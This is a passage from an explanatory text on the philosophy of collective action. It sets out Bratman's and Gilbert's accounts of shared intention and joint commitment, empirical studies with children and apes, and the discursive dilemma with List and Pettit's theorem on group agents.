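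The distributive and collective readings of "we painted a house" then differ in the order of "each" and "there was". On the distributive reading, for each of us there was an event of house-painting in which he or she was an agent, perhaps with a different house in each case. On the collective reading, there was one event of house-painting, and each of us was an agent in it. Neither reading refers to an agent other than Maya and Tom. Similarly, "everybody sang" means that each person sang, and "everybody" does not refer to an additional person.

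The analysis removes one reason for believing in group agents, but it doesn't prove there are none. "The company sold a factory" has a singular subject, so it needs further analysis. We also can't infer a shared intention from the collective reading, since that reading may also be true of polluters who never intended the damage they did. We still need a theory such as Bratman's to distinguish the polluters from the painters.

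### Captains, employees and strangers

Bratman developed his theory for small groups of equals, such as duets and quartets. Shapiro asks how far it can be extended, and begins with the example of friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip they could not coordinate during storms, and they lost time because nobody cared much whether they stopped in Maine. This time they appoint one of the group as captain.

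The captain intends that the others adopt her orders as sub-plans and revise any conflicting plans. The others intend to do so, and all of this is common knowledge. Her orders are therefore another way of making their sub-plans mesh. A sailor who ignores an order while still intending to defer to her is irrational. It doesn't follow that he has good reason to defer, since a bank robber who ignores his gang's leader can be irrational in the same way. Shapiro has to relax one of Bratman's requirements, because the crew may follow the captain's directions instead of responding to one another. The rest of the theory can stay as it is, which seems right, since the voyage is still the friends' own even though they chose someone to direct it.

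Shapiro thinks other cases require a different theory. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is leaving, and Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will be paid anyway. If Baker had intended that they paint the house, he would have tried to persuade Charlie to stay, told Abel, or picked up a brush himself. Evidently he intended only to scrape. Yet Shapiro says that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two will have intentionally painted the house together. Shapiro thinks many employees of large firms are like Baker, because they are paid whether or not the firm succeeds.

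Size is a problem even when everybody cares about the result. Suppose Abel, Baker and Charlie are planning a party, and any two of them could hold it. Abel knows that the others will go ahead without him, so he does not seem able to settle whether the party takes place. Bratman could answer that a party given by two of them would be a different project from one given by all three, but that does not help with the thousands of employees at Microsoft. If Abel works there and has never heard of Baker, Abel's intention cannot depend on whether Baker keeps his.

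Shapiro therefore proposes that people act together when they follow a shared plan. Each intentionally does her part, they resolve conflicts peacefully and openly, all of this is common knowledge, and the activity takes place because they are following the plan. They share the plan if somebody designed it at least partly so that they could carry out the activity and each of them accepts it. Accepting it means committing to do one's own part and to let the others do theirs. A member needn't know the whole plan, but she must be able to find out what it requires of her and of the people she is likely to deal with. Baker can meet these conditions without caring whether the house gets painted.

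Shapiro presents Baker and Charlie as a counterexample to Bratman. They are a counterexample to the version of the theory that Shapiro discusses, which treats Bratman's conditions as necessary. The later claim is only that the conditions are sufficient, so the example shows only that the theory does not cover every case. However, the theory may leave out most modern organisations.

In the example, Abel decided that somebody would paint the house, and Baker and Charlie decided only to do what he told them in return for money. Baker and Charlie acted together, but they were carrying out Abel's will. Shapiro begins his paper with a similar point from Marx, who wrote that the plan connecting wage labourers' work confronts them as "the powerful will of a being outside them". A shared plan of Shapiro's kind can therefore explain how many people act together without showing that they decided, as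 a group, to do so.

### Sharing a procedure

In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman extends his theory to organisations whose members do not share aims. They can still share a policy about procedure, such as a rule that a certain committee decides whom to admit. When the committee decides, the organisation has an intention, even if some members would have preferred a different decision and do not share that intention.

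This account fits the philosophy department better than the earlier ones. The seventeen members may never agree on what kind of philosopher they need, but they can all intend to fill the vacancy by majority vote and to abide by the result. If nine of them vote for a logician, the department has settled the matter, and the dean no longer has to choose. The members had a plan for turning their votes into a decision, so they have done more than hand her their rankings. Unlike Baker and Charlie, they also help make the decision they will carry out.

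A group whose members share plans in this way has a will in the sense that it can settle what it will do and act accordingly. But the members may have different reasons for the plan, which limits what anyone can infer from it. Suppose that, before Maya and Tom begin to paint, a neighbour offers them a chemical wash that removes mildew and leaves the colour unchanged. The wash would satisfy Tom but not Maya. They shared only the intention to paint the house, so neither they nor the neighbour can work out from it whether "they" would accept the wash instead. Similarly, if the department's logician turns the job down, nobody can work out the next choice from the fact that the department wanted a logician. Some of the nine may have voted for her because of her field and others because she was a good teacher, so the department will have to vote again.

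## Joint commitment

Maya and Tom can meet all of Bratman's conditions without owing each other anything. If Maya quits halfway through painting the house, she has dropped one of her own intentions, and Tom may be disappointed. Gilbert thinks Tom would also have a complaint against her, simply because they were painting it together. If Gilbert is right, sharing an intention involves more than personal intentions, however closely they interlock.

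### Jack and Sue

*Walking Together* (Gilbert 1990) contains the best-known example. Sue Jones is out walking when a man in a black cloak starts walking about a foot away from her. They are not walking together, and he may alarm her. Suppose instead that she recognises him as Jack Smith, whom she would like to get to know, and that he feels the same about her. Each now has the goal of walking beside the other but may suspect that the other would rather be alone.

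Gilbert then removes the uncertainty by having Jack say, "My goal right now is to go on walking in your company," and Sue say that she has the same goal. Both belong to a society of Literalists, who mean what they say and nothing more. If Jack now strides ahead, Sue may be surprised and think him foolish for neglecting his own goal. But she isn't entitled to scold him, because he has only told her what he wants.

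The case is different if Jack asks whether he may join her and Sue says she would like some company. If he then walks ahead, she can call out impatiently or tell him to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to. Gilbert infers that Jack has an obligation to notice the gap and do something about it, such as wait. Sue has the same obligation to him.

Self-interest does not explain this obligation. Jack would be wise to slow down if he wants Sue's company, but his foolishness in not doing so would not by itself give Sue a right to rebuke him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something, given what one wants, from having an obligation to do it. A general moral duty to make people happy does not explain the obligation either, because Jack might reject that duty, or even lack the idea of moral duty, and still know what going for a walk with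 someone involves.

### How people commit themselves jointly

According to *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), people who form a joint commitment must each openly express readiness to be committed together with the other, and this must be common knowledge between them. Jack does this by asking and Sue by accepting. People can also express their readiness without making an agreement. In one of Gilbert's examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and begin working out the details.

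Both people become committed at the same moment, whereas in an exchange of promises, whoever promised first would be bound before the other. In 1990 Gilbert described each person as making a special conditional commitment, but she has since stressed that a joint commitment is not made up of personal ones.

Jack and Sue are now committed to pursuing their goal "as a body", so they must imitate a single agent with that goal as far as they can through their separate actions. If our goal is to give the spare room one coat of paint and you have just painted this wall, I shouldn't paint it again. As in Bratman's theory, the details remain open to negotiation, but a party to a joint commitment may not turn down a reasonable proposal on a whim.

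The parties have these obligations because they made the commitment together. Gilbert takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that to demand something, in the full sense, is to demand it as one's own. A robber with a gun can order someone to hand over money, but he lacks the standing to demand it. Jack and Sue have decided together how each of them should act, so each has a kind of claim, or "dibs" as Gilbert puts it, on the other's future actions. A passer-by took no part in the decision, so Jack doesn't owe it to the passer-by to keep pace with Sue.

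Because the two parties to a joint commitment made it together, neither can cancel it alone. Gilbert imagines Queenie and Rom walking along a dusty road to go shopping when, halfway there, Queenie announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and if she asked him why not, he would only need to say that they are on their way to the shops. If she had asked whether he minded and he had said no, she would have done nothing wrong. People can also arrange from the start that either may stop at any time, as when Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along together for as long as it suits them both.

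Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed in any way a *plural subject*, and she thinks that every social group is one. The commitment need not concern a goal. Suppose Jack remarks on the terrific weather, Sue agrees, and they meet a friend who complains of the heat. Sue can reply, "We think it's great." A family may have many joint views and rules without any overall aim.

This theory explains the complaint against the friend who drove to another campsite. The ten friends committed themselves to Banff together, so she could not release herself by changing her mind.

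### Intending what no member intends

Gilbert had argued that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. She makes a similar claim about intentions, using the example of Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. Soon after they start, Ned privately decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive. She has decided the same thing and hasn't told him. When they meet Pam and she asks how far they intend to go, Olive answers that they intend to go to the top. Gilbert thinks this answer is true, even though neither Ned nor Olive now intends to get there.

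Ned and Olive's shared intention is a commitment they made together, so it lasts until they end it together. Each has privately decided not to act on it, as people sometimes do with commitments, but these separate decisions are not a joint decision to end it. If Ned said, "I'm too tired to go all the way, do you mind?" and Olive said that she was tired too, the shared intention would end.

Bratman doubts that what Ned and Olive still have is an intention. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), he discusses a similar pair, Marta and José, who have agreed to walk to the bank although neither intends to get there. Intentions normally explain how people coordinate, but the intentions Marta and José actually have would explain why their walk broke down. Bratman says the agreement may well create obligations, but we shouldn't infer a shared goal from them. He thinks our ordinary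 idea of acting together combines an understanding of what acting together is with an understanding of what people who do it normally owe one another. In his view, Gilbert builds the obligations into what acting together is.

Gilbert can answer that a collective goal explains what people do, even without a matching personal goal. "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why I am rushing forward. I know that I have a commitment I cannot cancel alone, and that the others can rebuke me if I hang back. This answer is plausible for many cases, but it doesn't apply to Ned and Olive, because their commitment hasn't motivated them.

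Both philosophers seem to be partly right. Suppose the members of a philosophy department decide together to hire a logician, and each then privately resolves to obstruct the search. The department has still made a decision, and the dean can hold its members to it, but she has little reason to expect them to hire anyone. Joint commitment settles what members may demand of one another, but a will should also guide what the group does, and joint commitment doesn't guarantee that.

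### Pillagers and gunmen

In Bratman's best-known counterexample, a pillager and a plunderer raid a village together, and the plunderer slacks off in his search for loot. The two are plainly acting together, but Bratman argues that the plunderer has no obligation to do his part, and that the pillager is not entitled to hold him to account, because they ought not to be raiding the village at all.

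Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, gives further examples. Members of an audience may spontaneously applaud together without having given one another any assurance. Two fans of the novelist Ayn Rand may sing together after each has said, "no obligations". A person may coerce another into joining in. If someone engaged in ethnic cleansing insisted that his partner needed his permission to leave, Bratman would call the claim "bluff", a word he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The others may be surprised when someone breaks off without warning, but their surprise does not mean that a right has been violated.

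Gilbert replies that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral ones. The pillagers owe it to each other to carry on, though neither ought to do so, all things considered. A pillager has the standing to rebuke his partner but would not be justified in doing so. The same distinction applies in innocent cases. If Queenie were so sensitive to criticism that a rebuke would make her seriously ill, Rom would still have the standing to rebuke her for slowing down, but it would usually be wrong to do so.

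Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, explains that an obligation of agreement lasts as long as the agreement does, whatever else comes up, while the other kind of obligation can disappear when something more urgent happens. In her example, Sally is out walking when a child falls nearby and breaks an arm, and she now has an obligation to help immediately. A minute later, an elderly person collapses with a heart attack. Sally no longer has an obligation to help the child immediately, so she doesn't violate it by running to the other patient. But if she had agreed to go to a party and missed it to save a life, she would have broken an agreement, even though she was right to break it.

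Such an obligation can also survive coercion. Many philosophers hold that nobody can agree to something at gunpoint, because an agreement has to be voluntary. Gilbert thinks that "voluntary" is ambiguous. If a trickster gets Betty to sign a contract by telling her that he wants her autograph, she never decides to sign the contract. If he points a gun at her, she does decide to sign it, though under terrible pressure. In another of Gilbert's examples, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. The father may have no moral claim on Ben, and Ben may be fully justified in running away, but according to Gilbert he would still be breaking an agreement. She points out that it would otherwise be hard to understand why anyone coerces an agreement. Emily's father does it because he wants Ben to feel bound after the gun is gone.

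Gilbert's reply to the case of the singers is different. She says that their "no obligations" is a side-agreement to proceed as if they had none. This is reasonable in itself, since two people who can dissolve a commitment together can also agree in advance not to enforce it. But it makes her claim hard to test, because whenever people act together and seem to owe each other nothing, she can say that they have tacitly waived what they owed. This is hard to believe of the audience, whose members had no chance to arrange anything, so she would do better to deny that they were acting together in her sense.

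Gilbert's reply about the pillagers is more convincing. The pillager's partner can say, "You're letting us down," and a villager hiding in a cellar cannot. This difference remains even though the raid is immoral. Bratman answers that the claim that someone owes something is substantive and needs a principle to support it. Gilbert's principle is that people who make a decision together gain authority over one another's part in it. The pillagers made their decision freely, so the principle can apply to them. Ben did little more than give in, and it is much less clear why that should give Emily's father any authority over him.

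Bratman explains differently why people who act together usually owe each other something. He relies on a moral principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which roughly requires us to meet expectations we have deliberately created in others. If Jack has led Sue to count on his company, he ought not to leave her without a word. Gilbert objects that expectations and reliance are consequences of a shared intention, whereas Rom seems to justify his complaint fully just by mentioning the trip to the shops. She also argues that Scanlon's principle shows at most that Jack is morally required to wait, not that Sue has a right to demand it.

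### Is the account circular?

Jack and Sue create their commitment in a short conversation, and a conversation looks like something people do together. If doing anything together requires a joint commitment, they would have needed an earlier one to talk, and a still earlier one to create that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several critics have raised an objection of this kind.

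Gilbert can reasonably reply that expressing readiness need not be a joint action. Jake can smile at Kirsten and Kirsten at Jake, each acting alone, and each can see the other's smile. That is enough for common knowledge, just as the picnickers in the park can all see one another running without doing anything together.

Jake and Kirsten are ready to be jointly committed, so Gilbert's explanation of how a joint commitment comes about already uses the notion of joint commitment. She treats that notion as basic and does not try to analyse it. She can therefore say when a joint commitment exists and what follows from it, but someone who didn't already have the idea could not learn it from her definition. The encyclopedia raises a related worry, that joint commitment may only be another name for the mutual obligations it is supposed to explain. Her account does add that the obligations come from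 joint authorship, but as Ben's case shows, that explanation becomes weaker when one of the authors had very little say.

Critics have also thought the rule about leaving too strict. The philosopher Abraham Roth suggests that each participant may have the authority to revise or drop a shared intention when circumstances change, and that the others must accept this unless they think the participant has made a mistake. On this view, Queenie could turn back without asking Rom if she saw a storm coming. Gilbert allows something like this when a person cannot go on. Someone who says "I can't walk any further" is usually just informing the others and expects them to accept it.

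### From a walk to a nation

Gilbert sees a resemblance between her plural subjects and Rousseau's social contract, in which people unite their forces under "a single moving power". Hobbes similarly described a commonwealth as a "real unity" of all its members, created by a covenant of every man with every man. If citizens are jointly committed to upholding their institutions, that could explain why they feel bound to obey their own country's laws and not another's.

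A familiar objection to contract theories is that citizens have no real choice. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued that people who can only accept the duties of citizenship or emigrate are in much the same position as people under coercion, so any agreement they seemed to make would not bind them. Gilbert answers that even a coerced agreement creates the kind of obligation she describes. This removes Simmons's objection but has an unwelcome implication. The subjects of a dictator who had forced them to pledge loyalty would owe one another obedience to him, though they might be fully justified in refusing it.

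A more basic difficulty is that few citizens ever did anything like asking, "May I join you?" Gilbert has worried that requiring people to express their readiness might limit how far her theory applies to politics. In *Walking Together* she even doubted that the United States was a clear case of a social group. She has since stressed that the parties to a joint commitment need not know each other personally. They can also commit themselves, within limits, to whatever some person or procedure decides. Citizens would then not have to express readiness for each new law, but they would still have to express it for the arrangement as a whole.

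It is unclear how citizens would express readiness for joint commitment. Paying taxes is not enough evidence, since a person may pay because he fears prison or because he regards the state as a common undertaking. If using the phrase "our government" is enough, most citizens are committed, but many would be astonished to learn it, which would fit badly with Gilbert's assumption that people who enter an agreement know they have done so. If only something more deliberate is enough, such as an oath of citizenship, most people born in a country have never done it. Joint commitment is therefore a good model of how a committee or a small association comes to have a will, but it is not yet a reason to conclude that a whole people has one.

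### Tomasello's claim about human beings

The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes joint commitment part of his theory of what distinguishes humans from other animals. In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that only humans form joint agencies, in which each partner has the goal that they act together, both know that they share it, and each has their own role. He thinks that at some point in human evolution, individuals came to depend on one another for survival, which favoured those who could cooperate in this way. Larger groups later added conventions, norms and institutions, which members enforce and teach to their children. Knowledge and tools could then accumulate across generations.

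Tomasello draws on both Bratman and Gilbert. His description of a joint goal is close to Bratman's, since each partner personally has the goal that they act together. Because partners may be tempted to opt out, they also make a joint commitment. One says, "Want to?", the other says, "Sure", and each may then rebuke the other for not playing his part or not sharing the spoils fairly. Gilbert holds that there is no collective goal before the commitment, but Tomasello thinks the commitment protects a joint goal that people could also have without it.

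### Children, apes and adults

In 2006, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello compared children aged 18 to 24 months with three young chimpanzees. Each took part in four activities with a human adult. Some activities had a practical aim, such as getting an object out of an apparatus, while others were games, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline. At a set point in each activity, the adult stopped taking part. Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back by communicating with him. None of the chimpanzees did, and they took no interest in the games.

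The researchers suggested that the children were trying to restore a shared goal. But the result does not show that the children thought the adult owed them anything. If Sue merely wanted Jack beside her, she would also try to get him back, and a child who had learned that the trampoline works only when an adult holds the other side might do the same. The evidence from chimpanzees is also limited, because three animals tested with a human partner cannot show what chimpanzees can do with each other.

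Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues came closer to Gilbert's example in 2009 by varying how a game began. In some cases an adult and a child first agreed to play together, and in others the adult joined in unasked while the child was playing. The adult then stopped. The 24 three-year-olds tried to re-engage her, or waited for her to start again, more often if they had agreed to play together. The 24 two-year-olds reacted in much the same way in both cases.

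In a second study, the researchers tempted 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away from a game they were playing with an adult. The children who had agreed to play together more often acknowledged that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy.

These studies support Gilbert's claim that openly expressed readiness changes what people expect of each other, and that merely being together or having similar goals does not have the same effect. Bratman could also accept the findings, since an agreement creates the expectations to which Scanlon's principle applies. The studies do not directly support the concurrence requirement, because a child who hands over a toy is giving notice that she is leaving rather than asking permission.

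In 2021, Raphaela Heesen and colleagues studied how great apes begin and end activities with each other. They looked for mutual gaze and communicative signals before and after 1,242 episodes of play and grooming among captive chimpanzees and bonobos. The apes often exchanged these at both points, with exchanges after 92 per cent of the bonobos' interactions and 86 per cent of the chimpanzees'. The researchers concluded that joint commitment, understood as a process of entering and leaving an activity, probably existed in the last common ancestor of humans and these apes.

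This weakens the contrast that the 2006 study suggested, because the apes were free to choose both the partner and the activity. But a bonobo that looks at its partner before leaving may be keeping up a useful relationship without regarding itself as bound. Tomasello objects that if apes share intentions and make commitments, it is unclear why they have not created cultures like ours. This objection is inconclusive, since apes may lack something else that such cultures need. The observations show that apes share some of the outward behaviour Gilbert describes, but not whether they recognise anything like Sue's right to rebuke Jack.

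Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar gave adults short stories about people acting together and asked what those people owed one another. In their first six studies, published in 2019, participants tended to think that acting together brings obligations, which favoured Gilbert's view over Bratman's. The researchers later investigated which obligations these were. Their results cast doubt on the idea that somebody who wants to leave must get the others' permission, and suggested that this obligation depends on an explicit promise.

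Gilbert sets out to describe the idea of acting together that people already have, so ordinary people's judgments about such stories bear on her account, even though they cannot settle whether the obligations exist. Her claim that participants owe each other something fits that idea well, but her rule against leaving without the others' concurrence seems to fit only some cases. Going by these results, the friend who drove to another campsite should at least have told the others that she wasn't coming to Banff. Whether she also needed their permission would depend on what they had promised one another when they chose Banff.

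## The discursive dilemma and group agents

The friends on their way to Banff had only one thing to decide, but most organisations have to make many decisions that fit together, because nobody can carry out inconsistent intentions. Sensible people who vote on each question may still end up with decisions that don't make sense overall. The best-known argument that some groups have attitudes of their own starts from the reason this happens.

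The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, a plaintiff sues for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The three judges take these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
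| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge has applied the law correctly to the facts as he sees them. If the court counts the votes on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts the votes on each of the two issues and then applies the law, it finds that there was a valid contract and that he broke it, so he loses. This conflict between the two methods is the doctrinal paradox. Both methods have merits, as Mongin (2018) points out in *Judgment Aggregation*. Voting on liability respects the judges' final opinions, while voting on the issues gives the court reasons for its ruling. Legal scholars disagree about which to use. A judge sitting alone never has to choose, because the two methods always give the same result for one person.

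The paradox can also arise when any one of several grounds is enough. Suppose a convicted man is entitled to a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges vote for a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

### The pay sacrifice

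The problem isn't confined to courts. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a company that its employees own. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and they can bear the loss of pay. After discussion, three workers hold these views:

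| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the chairman asks who wants to give up the rise, nobody will raise a hand. But the workers accept each of the three considerations by two votes to one, so if he has them vote on those and draws the conclusion that follows, he will have to announce that they are giving it up.

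This can happen because a different pair of workers supports each premise. Only someone who belongs to all the majorities accepts the conclusion. In the court that was one judge, and in the company it is nobody. Adding premises makes the conflict more likely. Suppose three people vote, every combination of answers is equally likely, and each premise has won a majority. With two premises, a majority still rejects the conclusion in 6 of the 16 cases. With three premises, a majority rejects it in 42 of 64. Members tend to agree more than this in real groups, so the figures are probably too high for most real groups.

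Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. According to Mongin, Pettit's version shifts attention from the conflict between two methods to the inconsistency of the group's judgments. Each worker's judgments are consistent, but the workers collectively hold that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, that they can bear the loss, and that these three things would justify the sacrifice, while also holding that they should not make it.

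The workers could also keep their vote against the sacrifice and overturn one of the premises, perhaps by concluding that they cannot bear the loss after all. In the contract case, the law requires the court to derive liability from the two issues, but nothing requires the workers to reason from premises to conclusion. Their dilemma is therefore whether to let the majority decide every question and risk inconsistency, or to ensure that the group is consistent by overruling a majority on at least one question.

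### List and Pettit's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to offer a way out. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules cannot provide one. They consider judgments that are simply yes or no, without degrees of confidence. The group has at least two members, and the propositions before it include at least P, Q, "P and Q", and "not-(P and Q)". Each member's judgments meet three demands:

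- *Completeness*: for every proposition before the group, she accepts either it or its negation.
- *Consistency*: she never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- *Deductive closure*: she accepts any proposition before the group that follows from others she accepts.

The judgments that an aggregation rule gives the group have to meet the same three demands, and the rule itself has to satisfy three conditions:

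- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of members' judgments that meet the demands.
- *Anonymity*: it gives the same result if members exchange their sets of judgments, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

Majority voting satisfies all three conditions. So do rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity, and even a perverse rule that accepts whatever a minority believes. The theorem states that no rule satisfying the three conditions always yields group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. (It resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings, but List and Pettit later showed that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other.)

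The proof needs only three people and a pattern of votes like the court's:

| | P | Q | P and Q | not-(P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Anonymity implies that only the number of supporters can matter, not who they are. Systematicity implies that the same number must have the same effect on every proposition. P, Q and not-(P and Q) have two supporters each, so the group must either accept all three or reject all three.

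If the group accepts P, Q and not-(P and Q), deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, since that follows from P and Q. It then accepts both "P and Q" and its negation, which is inconsistent. If the group instead rejects all three propositions, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which it has rejected. The rule therefore fails for these three people's judgments, which universal domain requires it to handle.

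The proof extends to larger groups. If the number of people is odd, we can add the extra people in pairs, with one person accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, one to Q and one to not-(P and Q), so the three propositions still have equal support. If the number is even, half the people can accept "P and Q" and the other half reject it. The proposition and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

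Systematicity is the most questionable of the conditions. It requires that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on what members think about that proposition, and that all propositions be treated alike. Mongin thinks it has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it, though he finds the first requirement, independence, easier to defend. If independence holds, whoever sets the agenda cannot change the answer to one question by adding or removing others.

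Later theorems needed only independence. Suppose the judges vote on the contract, the breach, liability and the legal rule that connects them. If a voting rule satisfies independence, accepts whatever all the judges accept, and always gives complete and consistent results, it must be a dictatorship, in which one judge's opinions always prevail. So the court can't avoid the problem just by treating some propositions differently from others.

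### Ways out and their costs

Courts and companies do reach decisions, so they must be giving up one of the conditions or demands. List and Pettit examine what a group would lose by giving up each one.

The problem disappears if members' views are similar enough. This solution gives up universal domain, the requirement that the rule work for every combination of views. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes one sufficient kind of similarity, called unidimensional alignment. It holds if we can arrange the members in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. If the number of members is odd, majority voting gives the group the judgments of the member in the middle, which are consistent because that member is consistent. The result resembles Black's theorem about the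 median voter.

The three workers fail this test. With three people, anyone who disagrees with both of the others on some question must stand at an end of the line. A disagrees with the others about the guard, B about the danger and C about the loss, so nobody can stand in the middle. But suppose B comes to doubt that the guard would work. Then they can stand in the order B, A, C, and the majority agrees with A on everything. It holds that the danger is serious and the loss bearable but the guard ineffective, and it rejects the sacrifice. This one change makes the group consistent, but a group cannot count on such a change whenever it needs one.

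Another solution is to give up anonymity and let one person's judgments count as the group's. Those judgments will be consistent if she is, but it is then doubtful whether the group has a will distinct from hers. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, notes that one could describe the result as a single individual who gets others to pursue her desires. A milder version gives someone the power to step in only when the votes conflict, and lets members appeal. List and Pettit think that company directors often have this role, since the shareholders can revolt.

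The chairman who takes three votes and deduces the conclusion gives up systematicity, because only the votes on the premises count. This procedure gives the group reasons for what it does, but it may commit the group to something that every member opposes. Members must also agree on which propositions are the premises. A worker who is surer that the sacrifice would be a mistake than she is about the danger, the guard or the loss will want to reason from the conclusion back to the premises.

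The procedure can also reward dishonesty. Worker A thinks the danger is serious but the guard is useless. If he says the danger isn't serious, only C will support the premise that it is, and A will keep his pay rise.

Deciding the premises first does not always make the group more accurate, either. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared the two methods using the framework of Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each of three judges has a probability of 0.6 of being right on each issue, and all these judgments are independent. Voting on the issues is then more likely to produce the right verdict when the defendant is liable, but less likely when the defendant is not. If the defendant is liable, the court reaches the right verdict with probability 0.42 by voting on the issues and 0.30 by voting on liability. If there was a valid contract but no breach, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.85.

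A group can also require more than a bare majority to accept a proposition. This gives up completeness, because the group may accept neither a proposition nor its negation. List and Pettit report that if there are *k* questions and the group accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do, it will never contradict itself. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any given proposition that the group accepts, so even across all *k* questions, the members who reject at least one accepted proposition cannot make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts them all, and since her judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

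With four questions, as in the company, more than three quarters of the members must agree, which for three workers means all of them. They reject the sacrifice unanimously but reach no view on the premises, so they have a decision but no agreed reasons for it. The court would not even reach a view on liability. Most groups cannot leave so many questions open.

A group could in principle keep its inconsistent judgments or refuse to draw conclusions from them. List and Pettit find neither option very attractive, because it is hard to see how such judgments could guide action. For example, if the workers' judgments support both giving up the pay rise and keeping it, the workers cannot act on all of them.

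### When past decisions bind

The workers agreed on what mattered before they voted, but many groups never do. The members of the philosophy department who voted for a logician had different reasons, so the department had no common premises to vote on. Pettit argues that such groups will face the dilemma anyway, because their past decisions become premises for new ones.

His example is a political party that decides everything by majority vote. In March it announces that it will not raise taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things. The example assumes that the party could not pay for both increases without raising taxes. Its members hold these views:

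| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no |
| Member B | no | no | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member's policy is consistent. A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes. But if the party follows the majority again in September, it will have made three promises that it cannot keep together, and voters may ridicule it. If it treats its earlier promises as binding, it must reject an increase that two of its three members want. It can sometimes take back a promise instead, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on its announcements.

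When a group is bound by its past decisions, the order of its votes affects the outcome. If the party had voted on other spending in June and on defence in September, the same members, with the same views, would have promised more for other services and less for defence. A person's plans also depend on which decision she made first. So a group that stands by its earlier decisions is doing what planners normally do, even if the effect of order may look arbitrary, as it did when a chairman could choose the winner of a cycle by arranging the votes.

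Pettit's more recent paper describes a less rigid procedure, which uses straw votes. The members vote on each question as it comes up and then check the result against their earlier votes. If it is consistent, they adopt it provisionally. Otherwise, they identify the conflicting votes and discuss which to reject. In September, the party could give up its promise on taxes, its promise on defence or the new spending. Any of these would make its policy consistent, and the members' votes do not determine which they should choose. If nobody will give way, they fail to form a group agent and may have to break up.

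### The argument for group agents

These procedures are the basis of Pettit's argument that some groups are agents. An agent, as he understands the term, pursues its goals in varying circumstances, guided by how it takes things to be. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright is an agent in this sense if it can detect a bottle's position and adjust its movements to it, but a sunflower that merely follows the sun is not.

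People can act together without forming a group agent. Suppose strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach her. They may well share an intention of the kind Bratman describes. But *Five elements of group agency* points out that nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. The strangers have a plan for this rescue but no procedure for making further plans. A lifeboat association has such a procedure, so we can sensibly ask what it would do in a situation that has never arisen.

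Pettit's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A group that pursues a purpose over time has to make judgments about what to do and how to do it.
2. Its past judgments bear on new questions, so sooner or later it will face a discursive dilemma.
3. If it tolerated inconsistent judgments, it could not pursue its purpose effectively, and neither its members nor outsiders would take it seriously.
4. It must therefore make sure that its judgments are consistent as a group, overruling the majority where necessary. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason".
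5. Something has beliefs and intentions only if they fit together rationally and it acts on them, at least when conditions are favourable.
6. A group that collectivises reason meets this standard, and there is no good ground for dismissing its beliefs and intentions as mere appearance.
7. Those attitudes can differ from the attitudes of every member. The group is therefore an agent in its own right, with attitudes that do not merely summarise those of its members.

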